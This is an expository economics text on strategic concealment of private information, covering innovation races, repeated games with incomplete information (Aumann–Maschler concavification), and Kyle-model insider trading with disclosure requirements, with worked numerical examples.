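At the original value of α = 0.5, the informed firm values secrecy at 0.7 and the uninformed firm values learning at only 0.1, so no charge can produce useful imitation. A charge above 0.1 makes the uninformed firm enter immediately. The informed firm then has no imitator to hide its information from, so it also enters immediately, and joint profit stays at 3.4.

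When the charge is smaller, both firms randomize. If the uninformed firm never waited, the informed firm would enter early to avoid the charge, but then the uninformed firm would wait to watch it. With a charge of 0.05, the informed firm enters early half the time and the uninformed firm waits about 7 per cent of the time.

### Why a firm may want a worse signal

A more accurate signal can lower the informed firm's profit. Suppose the informed firm leads when its signal is too weak to attract imitation. As the signal's accuracy p rises from 0.5 to just under 0.83, the firm's profit rises from 2 to 2.67. At 0.83 the rival becomes willing to imitate, so the informed firm starts to wait, and its profit drops back to 2. Even a perfect signal would bring it only 2.25. If the firm could choose its accuracy at no cost, it would choose one just below 0.83.

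The leader would also earn 2.67 if it could promise to ignore its signal one time in twelve. It would break that promise if it had the better signal, but it cannot act on information it never acquired.

In this example, the firm prefers the signal just below the threshold to a perfect one whenever α is less than about 0.63. Above that, competition is softer and the firm prefers the perfect signal, although a small improvement just past the threshold still makes it worse off. The result holds only if the rival knows that the firm has turned down better information and the firm expects to lead after doing so. If it expects to follow, a weak signal earns it only 2, and it would take the most accurate signal available. The usual criteria for choosing between equilibria do not determine which firm would lead.

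### How the better-informed firm can lose a race

A better-informed firm can also do worse than its rival when neither hides anything. *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2021) studies a race between an established firm and a startup to develop an innovation that may be impossible. Each firm pays a constant cost while it stays in the race. If the innovation is feasible, each has the same chance of success per unit of time, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. A firm that quits cannot return, and its rival sees it quit. Each firm starts with a private signal, good or bad, about whether the innovation is feasible. The firms are alike in every other respect, but the established firm has the more accurate signal.

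Both firms grow more pessimistic as long as neither succeeds. If λ is the rate at which each firm succeeds when the innovation is feasible, a period of length t without success multiplies the odds of feasibility by e^(−2λt) when both firms are working and by e^(−λt) when only one is. A firm with nothing more to learn from its rival should quit once its belief that the innovation is feasible is too low for the expected gain from continuing to cover the cost.

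In this numerical example, the innovation is feasible with probability one half. The established firm's signal is right 80 per cent of the time and the startup's 60 per cent. If the innovation is feasible, a firm working alone takes two years on average to succeed. A firm quits when its belief that the innovation is feasible falls to one in six. The table shows when each firm quits in Awaya and Krishna's equilibrium if neither has succeeded by then.

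| Established firm's signal | Startup's signal | Established firm quits after | Startup quits after |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 41 months | 41 months |
| good | bad | 31 months | 31 months |
| bad | good | 2.7 months | 12.4 months |
| bad | bad | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |

An established firm with a bad signal starts with a belief of 0.20, which falls to 1/6 after 2.7 months. It could stay longer to learn the startup's signal, but a startup with a bad signal would not quit until month 31. By then, the established firm would be far too pessimistic to continue even if it learned that the startup's signal was good. It therefore relies on its own signal and leaves.

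The startup learns much sooner. At 2.7 months, even a startup with a bad signal gives the innovation about a 35 per cent chance, so it does not yet want to quit. At that point it sees whether the established firm stays. If the established firm leaves, the startup knows that firm's more accurate signal was bad. A startup whose own signal was also bad leaves at once. One with a good signal lowers its belief to 23 per cent, which is still above the quitting point, and carries on alone for almost ten more months.

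The startup's whole advantage comes from that case. In the other three, the firms quit together and are equally likely to win. Overall, the startup wins 21.6 per cent of the time and the established firm 20.0 per cent. The startup also has the higher expected profit, because it takes the extra months only when they are worth their cost.

The established firm cannot gain by concealing its bad signal. If it stayed in the race, the startup would infer that it had good news and race for longer. It could feign pessimism only by leaving the race for good. It is at a disadvantage to the startup because it can learn less in time to use the information. Awaya and Krishna (2019) test this explanation in their October 2019 draft by supposing that neither firm can see the other quit. The game then has a single equilibrium, in which the better-informed firm earns more.

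When the startup's signal is sufficiently less accurate than the established firm's, the only equilibrium is the one in which the startup has the advantage. When the two signals are almost equally accurate, there is also an equilibrium with the roles reversed, in which the established firm learns more and wins more often.

The race also produces more successes than the firms would choose if they pooled their signals to maximise joint profit. In the example, two firms with bad signals work for 2.7 months, although they would not have started if they had pooled their signals.

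### Why the losing firm still wants its information

In the abstract of an April 2019 draft, Awaya and Krishna (2019) state that better information is a competitive disadvantage but still has positive value. The better-informed established firm makes less profit than the startup, but more than it would have made with a less accurate signal.

The October draft proves that each firm's profit rises with the accuracy of its own signal. A more accurate signal spreads a firm's possible beliefs more widely, and this raises its expected profit because it can quit after bad news and continue after good news. The established firm also gains when the startup becomes better informed, as long as the startup remains less informed than the established firm, because an established firm with a good signal eventually learns what the startup knows.

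The established firm would not gain by making itself ignorant to take over the startup's role. Awaya and Krishna consider a firm that replaces its experienced researchers with new graduates who have no idea whether the innovation is feasible. The firm would then learn from its rival, but when the rival quit after a bad signal, the firm would have no good news of its own to justify continuing. Both firms would earn the same amount, which is less than the established firm earned when it had the better signal.

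In Rasmusen and Yoon's model, by contrast, better information can lower a firm's own profit because the rival responds by becoming an imitator. In the race, the startup cannot gain a share of the prize by copying, and the established firm can always use a better signal to time its exit.

### Keeping a discovery secret

In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) study two firms racing to develop a product. Each can use an old technology or look for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster technology can patent it and sell its rival a licence, or keep the discovery secret. Patenting reveals that the firm is ahead, and the rival may then stop looking for the new technology and fall back on the old one, which gives the rival a better chance of finishing first.

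In a simple case of the paper's model, the old technology succeeds at a rate of 0.25 per year and the new one at a rate of 1. A firm doing research finds the new technology at a rate of 0.5, and each firm spends 1 per year. Suppose only one firm has found the new technology. If it stays silent, its rival goes on researching and wins with probability 1/6. If it patents, the rival can fall back on the old technology and win with probability 1/5, so the rival will only accept a licence that leaves it at least as well off as this fallback. With a prize of Π, the first firm expects 0.80Π − 0.20 from patenting and licensing and 0.83Π − 0.83 from silence, so silence is better when the prize exceeds 19.

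Large prizes favour secrecy because the first firm loses more by giving its rival a better chance of winning when the prize is larger. Sharing the technology saves both firms time and money, but this saving doesn't grow with the prize, since one of them will win it in any case.

The calculation assumes that a silent firm can keep using its discovery even if the rival later finds and patents it. The law gives some such protection through the prior-use defence. Kim and Poggi prove that firms conceal their discoveries when both the prize and this protection are large enough. Firms patent and license when protection is weak, or when it is strong but the prize is moderate, and innovation is then faster. *Preemption Games with Private Information* had also found, earlier, that stronger patent rights need not lead to more disclosure.

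Firms sometimes want their rivals to observe them. In *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (2025), a leading firm chooses whether to announce a pending patent application in order to influence its follower's research and behaviour in the product market. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can each develop at full speed or more slowly, and each detects a change in the other's speed only after a lag. For intermediate levels of risk, mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough, since a longer lag gives a firm more time to race ahead undetected. Both firms can then gain by committing to reveal their progress.

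### Making the date unpredictable

Secrecy also affects when firms act in a race, but firms can pause even when no one is hiding anything. In Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), *Racing with a rearview mirror*, everyone sees all investments and results, yet investment stops for a time when results are slow to arrive. Potential investors hold back because an earlier attempt may already have succeeded without anyone knowing yet.

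When firms do have private results, a predictable date of action creates two problems. Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, consider firms that may privately discover that a project is bad. The first to invest takes any profit. Suppose two firms plan to invest on the same date if they have found nothing wrong. Each could gain by investing slightly earlier, because it would be sure of being first. It would also have better reason to trust the project, because a firm that wins on the planned date must consider that its rival may have dropped out after finding a fault.

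For example, suppose the project is good with probability one half, and each firm has an even chance of detecting a bad project by the date both plan to move. If firms never disclose failures, a firm that wins on that date should give the project a 57 per cent chance of being good. If it had moved a moment earlier, the figure would have been 67 per cent. Each firm therefore wants to move just before the other. Bobtcheff and colleagues prove that unless every failure becomes public, fixed dates cannot form an equilibrium, so the firms must choose their dates at random. A firm known to disclose its failures less often than its rival has an advantage, because its silence is weaker evidence that the project is good.

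*Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai, 2022) shows how random stopping works when research is costly. Two players investigate a project that is either good or bad. Research can produce conclusive good news if the project is good, or conclusive bad news if it is bad. Bad news comes faster, so a player who has heard nothing grows more optimistic. She can abandon the project or commit to it, and the first to commit earns more. A player on her own would research until her belief reached a fixed cutoff and then commit. If she used that cutoff against a competitor, the competitor would know exactly when to commit to get ahead of her.

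In equilibrium, players with no news research for a while and then commit at random moments. They are willing to do so because, at each of those moments, continuing costs as much as it is worth:

cost of research + expected loss from being overtaken = expected gain from discovering in time that the project is bad

In Bai's main model, the players cannot see each other act, so randomising protects them from being overtaken and has no effect on leakage. In an extension, each immediately sees what the other does. If players committed only after good news, a commitment would prove that the project was good. Once they also commit at random without news, the other player cannot tell whether a commitment followed good news. If random commitments are as frequent as those that follow good news, seeing a commitment only doubles the odds that the project is good. The observer then continues researching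 or acts as she would if she were alone with her new belief.

Bai's players can disguise their signals in this way because they are indifferent between committing now and a little later, whereas Rasmusen and Yoon's leader could not because it always strictly preferred one market to the other. But Bai's players abandon the project only after conclusive bad news, so anyone who sees a competitor give up still learns that the project is bad. Bai proves that this equilibrium exists when the cost of research is low, the initial belief lies in a middle range, and the penalty for coming second is the same whether the project is good or bad.

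## Solving for distortion when the same opponent keeps watching

In the entry game and the innovation races, each firm made only a few decisions from which a rival could learn. When the same two parties face each other round after round, any action that uses private information also reveals some of it, and the opponent can exploit it for the rest of the game. Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied this problem between 1965 and 1968 for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, with repeated disarmament talks in mind. Their five papers, collected in Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information, vol 1*, became the basis for calculating how much of her information a player should use.

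### The repeated game

Each state has its own table of payoffs. Chance picks the state once, at the start, and only the informed player learns which it is. In every round she chooses a row of the table while her opponent, the observer, chooses a column, and each then sees the other's choice. The table for the true state fixes what he owes her for that round, but he does not see the amounts during play. She wants to maximize the average payment over a very large number of rounds, and he wants to minimize it.

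The observer has no signal of his own, so his belief equals the social belief. With two states, a and b, this belief is a single number p, the probability he assigns to a.

*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) presents three of the field's standard examples, which we call the matching, avoidance and three-column games. The table lists the informed player's payoffs by column, from left to right. The two states are equally likely at the start of each game.

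| Game | Her row | Payoffs in state a | Payoffs in state b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Top | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Matching | Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Avoidance | Top | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Avoidance | Bottom | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Three-column | Top | 4, 0, 2 | 0, 4, −2 |
| Three-column | Bottom | 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, 2 |

In the matching game, the informed player earns 1 if the players choose Top and Left in state a, or Bottom and Right in state b. Her myopic action is therefore Top in a and Bottom in b. It earns her an average of 1/2 in the first round whatever the observer does, but it also reveals the state to him. From then on he chooses Right in a and Left in b, and she earns nothing.

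### What she earns by ignoring what she knows

Suppose instead that she plays the same way in both states. Her choices then reveal nothing about the state, and the two players in effect face the average of the two tables, weighted by the observer's belief. The most she can secure per round in this average game is the non-revealing value, u(p).

In the matching game, the average payoff is p for Top and Left, 1 − p for Bottom and Right, and 0 otherwise. If she plays Top with probability 1 − p, she earns p(1 − p) against either column, and she cannot guarantee more. The same calculation for the avoidance game gives −p(1 − p). In the three-column game, the graph of u is M-shaped. It rises linearly from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1/4, falls back to 0 at p = 1/2, and repeats the pattern up to p = 1.

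Aumann and Maschler proved that her long-run value is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u, called the concavification of u and written cav u. Its graph looks like a string pulled tight over the top of u. The next table compares cav u with her other options at even odds. The "actions unobserved" column is the hidden-action benchmark.

| Game | Actions unobserved | Information never used | State fully revealed | Best long-run play |
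|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Avoidance | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-column | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the matching game, u is already concave, so cav u equals u and the informed player does best never to use her information. At even odds, she tosses a fair coin every round and picks the wrong row half the time, so she earns half of what she could have earned unobserved.

In the avoidance game, u is zero at both ends and negative between them, so its concave envelope is a flat line at zero. The informed player plays Top in state a and Bottom in state b from the first round. The observer learns the state at once, but no column can bring her payoff below zero.

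### Revealing part of the information

In the three-column game, the informed player does better by partly revealing the state than by revealing it fully or hiding it. She picks a row before the first round and plays it in every round. She picks Top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b. By Bayes' rule, an observer who starts with a belief of 1/2 in state a raises it to 3/4 if he sees Top and lowers it to 1/4 if he sees Bottom.

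After Top, he expects to pay 3 if he chooses Left and 1 if he chooses Middle or Right. After Bottom, the same holds with Left and Middle exchanged. She therefore earns at least 1 on average, although she would earn nothing by hiding the state or by revealing it fully. If he knew the state was a, he would choose Middle and pay nothing. But after Top he believes the state is a with probability 3/4, and Middle costs him 4 if it is not. Right costs him 2 if her row fits the state and earns him 2 if it does not. He would therefore pay nothing on average by choosing Right if her row were unrelated to the state, but it fits three times out of four.

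Aumann and Maschler's splitting lemma generalises this device. She can divide the observer's belief among any set of new beliefs that average to the current one by choosing each action s with the right probability in each state:

chance of s in state a = overall chance of s × belief in a after s ÷ current belief in a

With the numbers above, this gives 1/2 × 3/4 ÷ 1/2 = 3/4. If the observer had started with a belief of 0.4, the informed player could still have produced the beliefs 3/4 and 1/4 by picking Top with probability 0.56 in state a and 0.125 in state b. For starting beliefs below 1/4 or above 3/4, u and cav u coincide, so she would reveal nothing.

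### Why she cannot do better

The more her choice of row depends on the state, the more the observer's belief moves, and in Renault's proof the two quantities are exactly equal on average. But the expected squares of the changes in his belief, summed over the whole game, come to at most p(1 − p), or 1/4 at even odds. So his belief eventually almost stops moving, which means that she is playing almost the same way in both states and earning about u at whatever belief he has reached. His possible final beliefs average to his initial one, so she cannot earn more than the best average of u over such a set of beliefs, which is cav u.

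In this argument, the observer responds to his updated belief, which he can calculate only if he knows her strategy. Elon Kohlberg showed in 1975 that he can also hold her to cav u without knowing her strategy. The observer does not see payoffs, but he knows both tables and has seen every choice, so he can track what she would have earned so far in each state. In the three-column game, he tries to keep her running average payoff in each state at or below 1.

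Suppose she has opened with Top and he mixes Middle and Right equally. While she stays with Top, she earns 1 per round in either state. In state b she could switch to Bottom and earn 3 per round, but the running average for state b would then climb above 1, and he would answer with Left, which gives her 0 in b. Renault shows that such rules limit her to cav u plus an amount that shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds.

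The uninformed player can hold the informed player to a payoff of 1 in each state, so she is indifferent between the two opening rows and willing to randomise. Kamenica and Gentzkow's theorem on persuasion uses the same concavification, but their sender has to commit to a disclosure rule in advance, which the informed player here does not need to do.

*The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) extends part of the result beyond average payoffs. It allows any payoff that depends only on long-run behaviour, meaning that changing a finite number of rounds does not affect it. A research contest won by whoever keeps the frequency of breakthroughs above some threshold would qualify, but discounted payoffs do not. The most the informed player can guarantee is still cav u, and she still needs only one disclosure, at the start.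 Releasing the information in stages would not help her, because the observer could wait until she had finished without losing anything.

The observer's side of the result does not carry over. Without a payoff for each round, he has no running averages to track, so he must respond to his changing belief, which requires knowing her strategy. Castellon Koltun and colleagues construct a game in which no single strategy of his limits her to the amount she can guarantee.

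### When the game is short

A very patient player can ignore what she earns in any few rounds, but in a short game those rounds matter. Renault reports that her average payoff never rises as the game gets longer. In the matching game at even odds, her value is 1/2 for one round, 3/8 for two and 1/3 for three, and it approaches 1/4 as more rounds are added. In the two-round game, an optimal strategy is to hide the state in the first round and use it in the second, when the observer can no longer respond. Over T rounds her average exceeds 1/4 by at most 1/√T, so over 100 rounds it is no higher than 0.35.

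*On Repeated Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information and Asymptotically Bounded Values* (Sandomirskiy, 2015) studies games in which u is zero at every belief, so everything she earns comes from knowing the state. In some of these games, her total gain grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so playing four times as long doubles the total and halves the average per round. In others, the total stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts.

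Which of these happens depends largely on how the observer's best play changes with his belief. In an example that Shmuel Zamir published in 1971, an observer who thinks nobody knows the state should play Left with a probability that rises smoothly from 1/4 to 1/2 as his belief shifts from one state to the other. His play is exactly right for only one belief, and the informed player can profit by letting her choices depend very slightly on the state, which leaks her information slowly and lets her keep earning for a long time.

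Suppose instead that her payoff from (Top, Left) is 1 in state a and −1 in state b, her payoff from (Bottom, Right) is −1 in a and 1 in b, and her payoff from every other combination is 0. The observer should play Right when a is more likely and Left when b is. Shifting his belief a little does not change his best column, so she gains nothing by leaking a little information. Her best strategy is to reveal the state in the first round, and her total gain never exceeds 1/2.

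### When the state changes

If the state can change during the game, what the observer has learned goes out of date. Bressaud and Quas (2014), in *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information*, study the matching game when the state stays the same from one round to the next with probability s. If s is 1, her value is 1/4, as before. If s is 1/2, each round's state is a fresh draw, so a leak does her no harm and she earns 1/2 by taking her myopic action every time. Hörner, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille had shown that the value is s/(4s − 1) for s between 1/2 and 2/3.

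The strategy is easy to follow at s = 2/3, where the value is 0.4. Suppose the informed player has just revealed the state. The observer then assigns probability 2/3 to the state being the same in the next round. She chooses the row that fits the current state every time if the state has switched, but only half the time if it has not. Given the observer's belief, her expected payoff is 1/3 whichever column he picks.

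If she chooses the row that fits the likelier state, he knows this state holds, and the next round starts from 2/3 again. If she chooses the other row, he cannot tell whether the state has switched or she is disguising it, and his belief returns to even odds. She then uses her information openly for one round, which earns her 1/2 and reveals the state. His belief is at 2/3 in three fifths of the rounds and at even odds in the other two fifths, so she averages 0.4 per round.

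Bressaud and Quas proved that this strategy remains optimal for s up to about 0.719 but is not optimal at a value near 0.733. Hörner and colleagues had already found it optimal at about 0.759, so it does not fail at every higher value.

*Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) considers players who move so often that the state rarely changes between moves. While the informed player reveals nothing, the observer's belief drifts towards the long-run frequency of each state. She lets it drift as long as it stays in a range that suits her. When it reaches the edge of a range she wants to avoid, she releases just enough information to hold his belief there until, at a random moment, it jumps to the other side of that range. Her best strategy therefore alternates between silence and disclosure, whereas if the state were fixed,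 she would disclose information only once, at the start.

In their version of the matching game, the informed player never uses her information even though the state changes, whereas Bressaud and Quas's player uses hers regularly. The results differ because of how many moves the observer can make before his knowledge goes out of date. When he can make very many moves, a leak lowers her payoff almost as much as it would if the state were fixed.

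### When several opponents watch

A disclosure meant for one opponent may reach another. Pahl (2023), in *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-Sum Games*, considers an informed player who plays the matching game against one opponent and the three-column game against another, with the same state governing both. If neither opponent could see the other game, she would earn 1/4 from the matching game and 1 from the three-column game, or 1.25 in total. But the disclosure that earns her 1 in the three-column game also moves the matching opponent's belief to 1/4 or 3/4, where the matching game is worth only 3/16 to her. Pahl calls this information spillover, and it reduces the total the player can guarantee to about 1.19. If the two games had independent states, she would lose nothing.

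She can recover the loss if her opponents cooperate. In the three-column game, the players can follow a fixed four-round cycle in which the opponent plays Left, Middle, Right and Right, and she plays Top in one of the Right rounds and Bottom in the other. The cycle gives her a total of 4 in either state, an average of 1 per round, and reveals nothing. The opponent would prefer to play Right every time and lose nothing on average. If he did, she would go back to disclosing part of her information, and he would lose 1 per round anyway. If she left the cycle, her opponents would track what she could have earned in each state and limit her payoff. A similar cycle in the matching game gives her an average of 1/4 per round.

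Pahl proves that if each game on its own has an equilibrium in which the informed player reveals nothing, as both do here, then every total from the guaranteed amount up to the full sum is an equilibrium payoff. In other games, no equilibrium reaches the full sum.

Opponents may also come one after another, each staying for a single round. Sorin and Beaud (2000) showed in *Sequence of opponents and reduced strategies* that the informed player never does worse against such a sequence than against one long-lived observer, and sometimes does strictly better. According to Waizmann (2022) in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, her value is cav u in both cases if everyone sees all past actions. How long opponents stay can matter when seeing her action is costly.

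Waizmann's example adds a third column to the matching game. The observer loses 2 in either state by choosing it, but it is the only way to find out which row the informed player chose. A patient observer would choose it occasionally, at random, which would limit her payoff to 1/4 when the two states are equally likely. An observer who plays only one round never chooses it, because he ignores the benefit to his successors, as agents do in the standard herding model. She can then use her information in every round and earn 1/2.

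### Two competitors who exchange disguised beliefs

So far, only one side has had information to hide. In Raghavan, Niazi and Johansson's *Sequential Binary Hypothesis Testing with Competing Agents under Information Asymmetry* (2025), two agents race to find out which of two states is true. In each round, each agent makes a private observation, updates its belief and sends the other a message. It then either stops and declares a state or continues to the next round. The first to reduce its chance of error to a set limit, such as 5 per cent, wins. Each agent also wants to make the other's decision less accurate.

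An agent may send either its true belief in one of the states or the inverted belief, which is 1 minus the true one. Raghavan and colleagues find that the best rule is to choose between them by tossing a fair coin. If an agent usually told the truth or usually lied, its opponent could adjust its own belief towards or away from the message. With a fair coin, the message gives no guidance, so each agent judges the state from its own observations alone.

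The messages still affect when the agents stop. An agent that is 96 per cent sure of one state sends either 0.96 or 0.04, and either number reveals how sure it is. If the limit is 5 per cent, the other agent knows that its competitor is about to stop. Having lost the race, it stops too and declares the state it currently thinks more likely.

In the simulation, agent B's observations are much more informative than agent A's. An agent needs log-odds of 2.94 in favour of one state to reach a 5 per cent chance of error. When the first of the two states is true, each observation adds an average of 0.50 to B's log-odds and 0.14 to A's. Over 100 trials, B would have needed an average of 7.95 rounds on its own and A 19.70. With messages, both stopped after an average of 6.95 rounds.

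Raghavan and colleagues take this as evidence that communication has value even between competitors. But the process ends as soon as the faster agent is ready, so its length is the shorter of the two agents' separate times. Nearly all the saving goes to A, which stops almost 13 rounds sooner because it gives up before it has enough evidence. In one trial, A would have needed 21 observations, but B stopped after five. The winner's chance of error is at most 5 per cent, while the loser's could be as high as 50 per cent. If A still gained from being right after losing the race, it might prefer to keep observing.

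Honest messages could speed up learning. If the two agents' observations are independent given the state, pooling them would add 0.64 to the log-odds per round when the first state is true, compared with 0.50 for B alone. Both agents would then reach the 5 per cent limit.

The coin toss hides the sender's opinion only because each agent doesn't know how the other's observations are distributed. After one observation in the simulation, A's belief in the second state must be 0.40, 0.43, 0.67 or 0.71. No two of these values add up to 1, so if B knew A's possible observations, it could tell immediately whether a message was inverted and recover A's true belief. The coin toss would hide A's opinion from an informed receiver only if the evidence for the two states were symmetrical, so that a belief of 0.71 in one state was exactly as common as a belief of 0.71 in the other.

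The restricted messages also prevent an agent from faking its confidence. If A is only 60 per cent sure, it has to send 0.6 or 0.4. If it could send any number, it could send 0.97, and B would think the race was over, stop and guess. Both agents would have this reason to exaggerate, so neither could rely on the other's messages to tell when the race was ending. They could still stop early if each could see the other stop, even without seeing which state the other had declared.

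## Solving for trades when prices reveal what traders know

In the repeated games above, an opponent could infer the state from the informed player's choices and use that knowledge against her. In a financial market, each purchase by an informed trader makes her next one more expensive.

A price that moves with beliefs also prevents the cascades of the standard model. After two adoptions in the running example, the social belief stood at 0.84 and Carol adopted regardless of her signal. Suppose she could buy or sell an asset worth 1 in the High state and nothing in the Low state. If her trade revealed nothing, the price would be 0.84. But she would value the asset at 0.93 after a high signal and buy, or at 0.70 after a low signal and sell, so her trade would reveal her signal. Vives (2009), in *Price and information dynamics in financial markets*, credits Avery and Zemsky with stressing this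 point. Herding can return if the asset has three possible values, or if traders do not know how accurate other people's information is.

Carol trades one unit once, so revealing her signal costs her nothing. A trader who chooses how much to buy must account for larger orders moving the price further.

### One insider and one round of trading

The standard model of such a trader is in Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). An insider knows what an asset will be worth. Noise traders buy and sell it for reasons unrelated to its value. Both submit their orders at the same time to market makers, who see only the net total and fill it. Competition forces the market makers to set the price equal to the asset's expected value given that total.

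The value v follows a normal distribution around the starting price p₀, with standard deviation σv. The noise traders' net order is also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σu. Finding the equilibrium takes four steps.

1. Suppose the price is p₀ + λ × total order. The number λ is the price impact, the amount by which one extra share moves the price.
2. An insider who orders x shares expects to earn (v − p₀ − λx)x. This is largest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), which is half the order that would push the expected price all the way to v. Her trading intensity β, the number of shares she orders per unit of mispricing, is therefore 1/(2λ).
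3. Market makers who know β use Bayes' rule to estimate v from the total order, which gives λ = βσv²/(β²σv² + σu²).
4. Solving the two equations together gives β = σu/σv and λ = σv/(2σu).

Suppose the value has a standard deviation of 10 and noise trading has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. The insider then orders 100 shares per unit of mispricing, and the price impact is 0.005 per share. If the starting price is 100 and the asset is worth 110, she buys 1,000 shares. She expects this to raise the price to 105, which would earn her 5 per share, or 5,000 in total. Her average profit over all possible values is σvσu/2, which is also 5,000, and the noise traders lose the same amount.

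The insider's order varies as much as the noise traders' order does, so half of the variation in the total reflects what she knows. Seeing the total therefore halves the prior variance, from 100 to 50. If noise trading doubles, the insider doubles her order and the price impact halves, which leaves the price as informative as before and doubles her profit.

The hidden-action benchmark has no finite value in this game. If nobody could see the orders, the price would stay at p₀ and the insider would want to trade without limit.

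She gains nothing by disguising her order with random trades. Market makers do not see her strategy, so adding noise to her order does not change how they set prices. Adding a random z shares moves her away from her best order and costs her, on average, λ times the variance of z. Random trades with a standard deviation of 500 shares would cost her 1,250.

That conclusion assumes that traders can place orders of any size and that the price is linear in those orders. *Insider trading in discrete time Kyle games* (2023) examines a two-round market with an asset worth 0 or 1, where each noise order is a single unit. If noise orders are rare enough, an insider with good news randomises between buying and doing nothing in the first round.

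### Spreading orders over time

When the insider can trade again, she has a second reason to limit her order, because moving the price towards the true value leaves less mispricing to exploit later. In Kyle's model with several rounds, her expected profit from later rounds rises with the square of the remaining mispricing, and one can solve for her orders by working backwards from the last round.

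If the same amount of noise trading is spread over two rounds, the noise trading in each round has a standard deviation of 707 shares. An insider who ignored the second round would order 71 shares per unit of mispricing in the first, but in equilibrium she orders only 47. This leaves 69 per cent of the prior variance after the first round, compared with 50 per cent if she were myopic. In the second round she has no future profits to protect, so she trades as in the one-round model and orders 85 shares per unit of the remaining mispricing. She earns 6,206 in total, compared with 6,036 if she were myopic and the market makers knew it.

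As trading becomes continuous, the insider's expected profit rises to 10,000, double what she earns in a single round. Her information enters the price at a constant rate, and the price reaches the true value just as trading ends. The price impact stays constant at 0.01. If traders expected it to fall, the insider could push the price away from the true value with small orders while the impact was high, then trade back in larger quantities once it had fallen, for unlimited profit. If they expected it to rise, she would use all her information before it did.

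Kyle's insider reveals her information continuously because new noise trading hides part of it in every round, whereas Aumann and Maschler's informed player discloses only once.

Competition among insiders can speed up or slow down the release of their information into prices. According to Vives, insiders who all know the true value race to trade on it, and as trading rounds become more frequent, the price reveals it almost immediately. Insiders with different signals may instead delay and trade cautiously, both to learn from their rivals and to keep their rivals from learning from them. An aggressive order reveals more to rivals than to market makers, because rivals can combine it with their own signals. In a continuous-time version, prices eventually become less accurate than they would be with only one insider.

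### When the insider must disclose each trade

In the United States, company insiders must report their trades in the company's shares, and the regulator publishes the reports. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) adds this requirement to Kyle's model, so everyone learns after each round how much the insider traded.

The informed trader can no longer follow a fixed rule in equilibrium. If market makers expected her always to order 47 shares per unit of mispricing, they would work out the exact value from her report and hold the price there whatever orders arrived next. She could therefore order the wrong amount in the first round, convince them of a false value, and then trade without limit at the wrong price.

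In equilibrium, she adds random trades to every order except the last. She will do this only if she is indifferent between orders of different sizes, and the prices that follow disclosure make her so. With two rounds, let g be the initial mispricing and λ the price impact in both rounds. If she trades x shares in the first round, market makers revise their estimate by 2λx after reading her report. The mispricing left for the second round is g − 2λx, and her expected profits from the two rounds add up to

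(gx − λx²) + (g − 2λx)²/(4λ) = g²/(4λ)

The order x no longer appears on the right-hand side. The table gives an example in which the asset is worth 110, the starting price is 100 and the price impact is 0.005.

| First-round order | Expected first-round profit | Estimate after disclosure | Expected second-round profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| buy 1,000 | 5,000 | 110 | 0 | 5,000 |
| buy 500 | 3,750 | 105 | 1,250 | 5,000 |
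| none | 0 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| sell 1,000 | −15,000 | 90 | 20,000 | 5,000 |

The insider, unlike Rasmusen and Yoon's market leader, can disguise her signal by randomising her trades, because each share she buys now reduces her later profit by exactly as much as it earns.

What market makers must believe determines how much randomness she adds to her orders. In the first of two rounds, she orders 50 shares per unit of mispricing and adds a random trade with a standard deviation of 500 shares. Half the variance of her order then comes from her information and half from the random trade, and her total order has the same variance as noise trading. When she knows the asset is worth 110, she has a 16 per cent chance of selling it in the first round. Averaged over all possible values, she trades against her information a quarter of the time. Huddart and colleagues call this dissimulation and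 distinguish it from manipulation.

The next table compares the two-round market with and without disclosure, holding noise trading constant.

| | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Price impact in round 1 | 0.0065 | 0.0050 |
| Price impact in round 2 | 0.0059 | 0.0050 |
| Prior variance left at the round 1 price | 69% | 75% |
| Prior variance left when round 2 begins | 69% | 50% |
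| Prior variance left at the round 2 price | 35% | 25% |
| Insider's expected profit | 6,206 | 5,000 |

Disclosure makes the first-round price slightly less accurate, because the insider's random trades obscure her information, but her report more than makes up for this. Huddart and colleagues find that, overall, prices absorb information faster than in Kyle's model and the insider earns less.

If total noise trading stays the same, her profit with disclosure is 5,000 however many rounds there are, so disclosure removes all the gain from trading repeatedly. With more rounds, random trading makes up more of her early orders. In a ten-round market, it accounts for nine tenths of the variance of her first order, half of the variance of her ninth and none of her tenth.

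### Information that keeps arriving

Insiders often learn things over time, which changes how much they need to hide. In *Kyle Meets Friedman*, by Yan, Yang and colleagues, the insider receives new private information before each round and discloses her trade afterward. They prove that she behaves like a consumer who can save but not borrow, with information as her income and trading on it as her spending. She would like to use the same amount of information in every round, but she can't use what she has not yet received.

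Suppose there are two rounds and the total variance of 100 arrives in two parts. If 80 arrives before the first round and 20 before the second, the insider saves 30 for later and uses 50 in each round. She does this by adding random trades that account for 37.5 per cent of the variance of her first order. If 20 arrives first and 80 second, she uses all of it as it arrives and adds no random trades. Her disclosed trade in the first round then reveals all she knows at that point, but she learns more before the second. She saves more when she is less certain how much information will arrive later.

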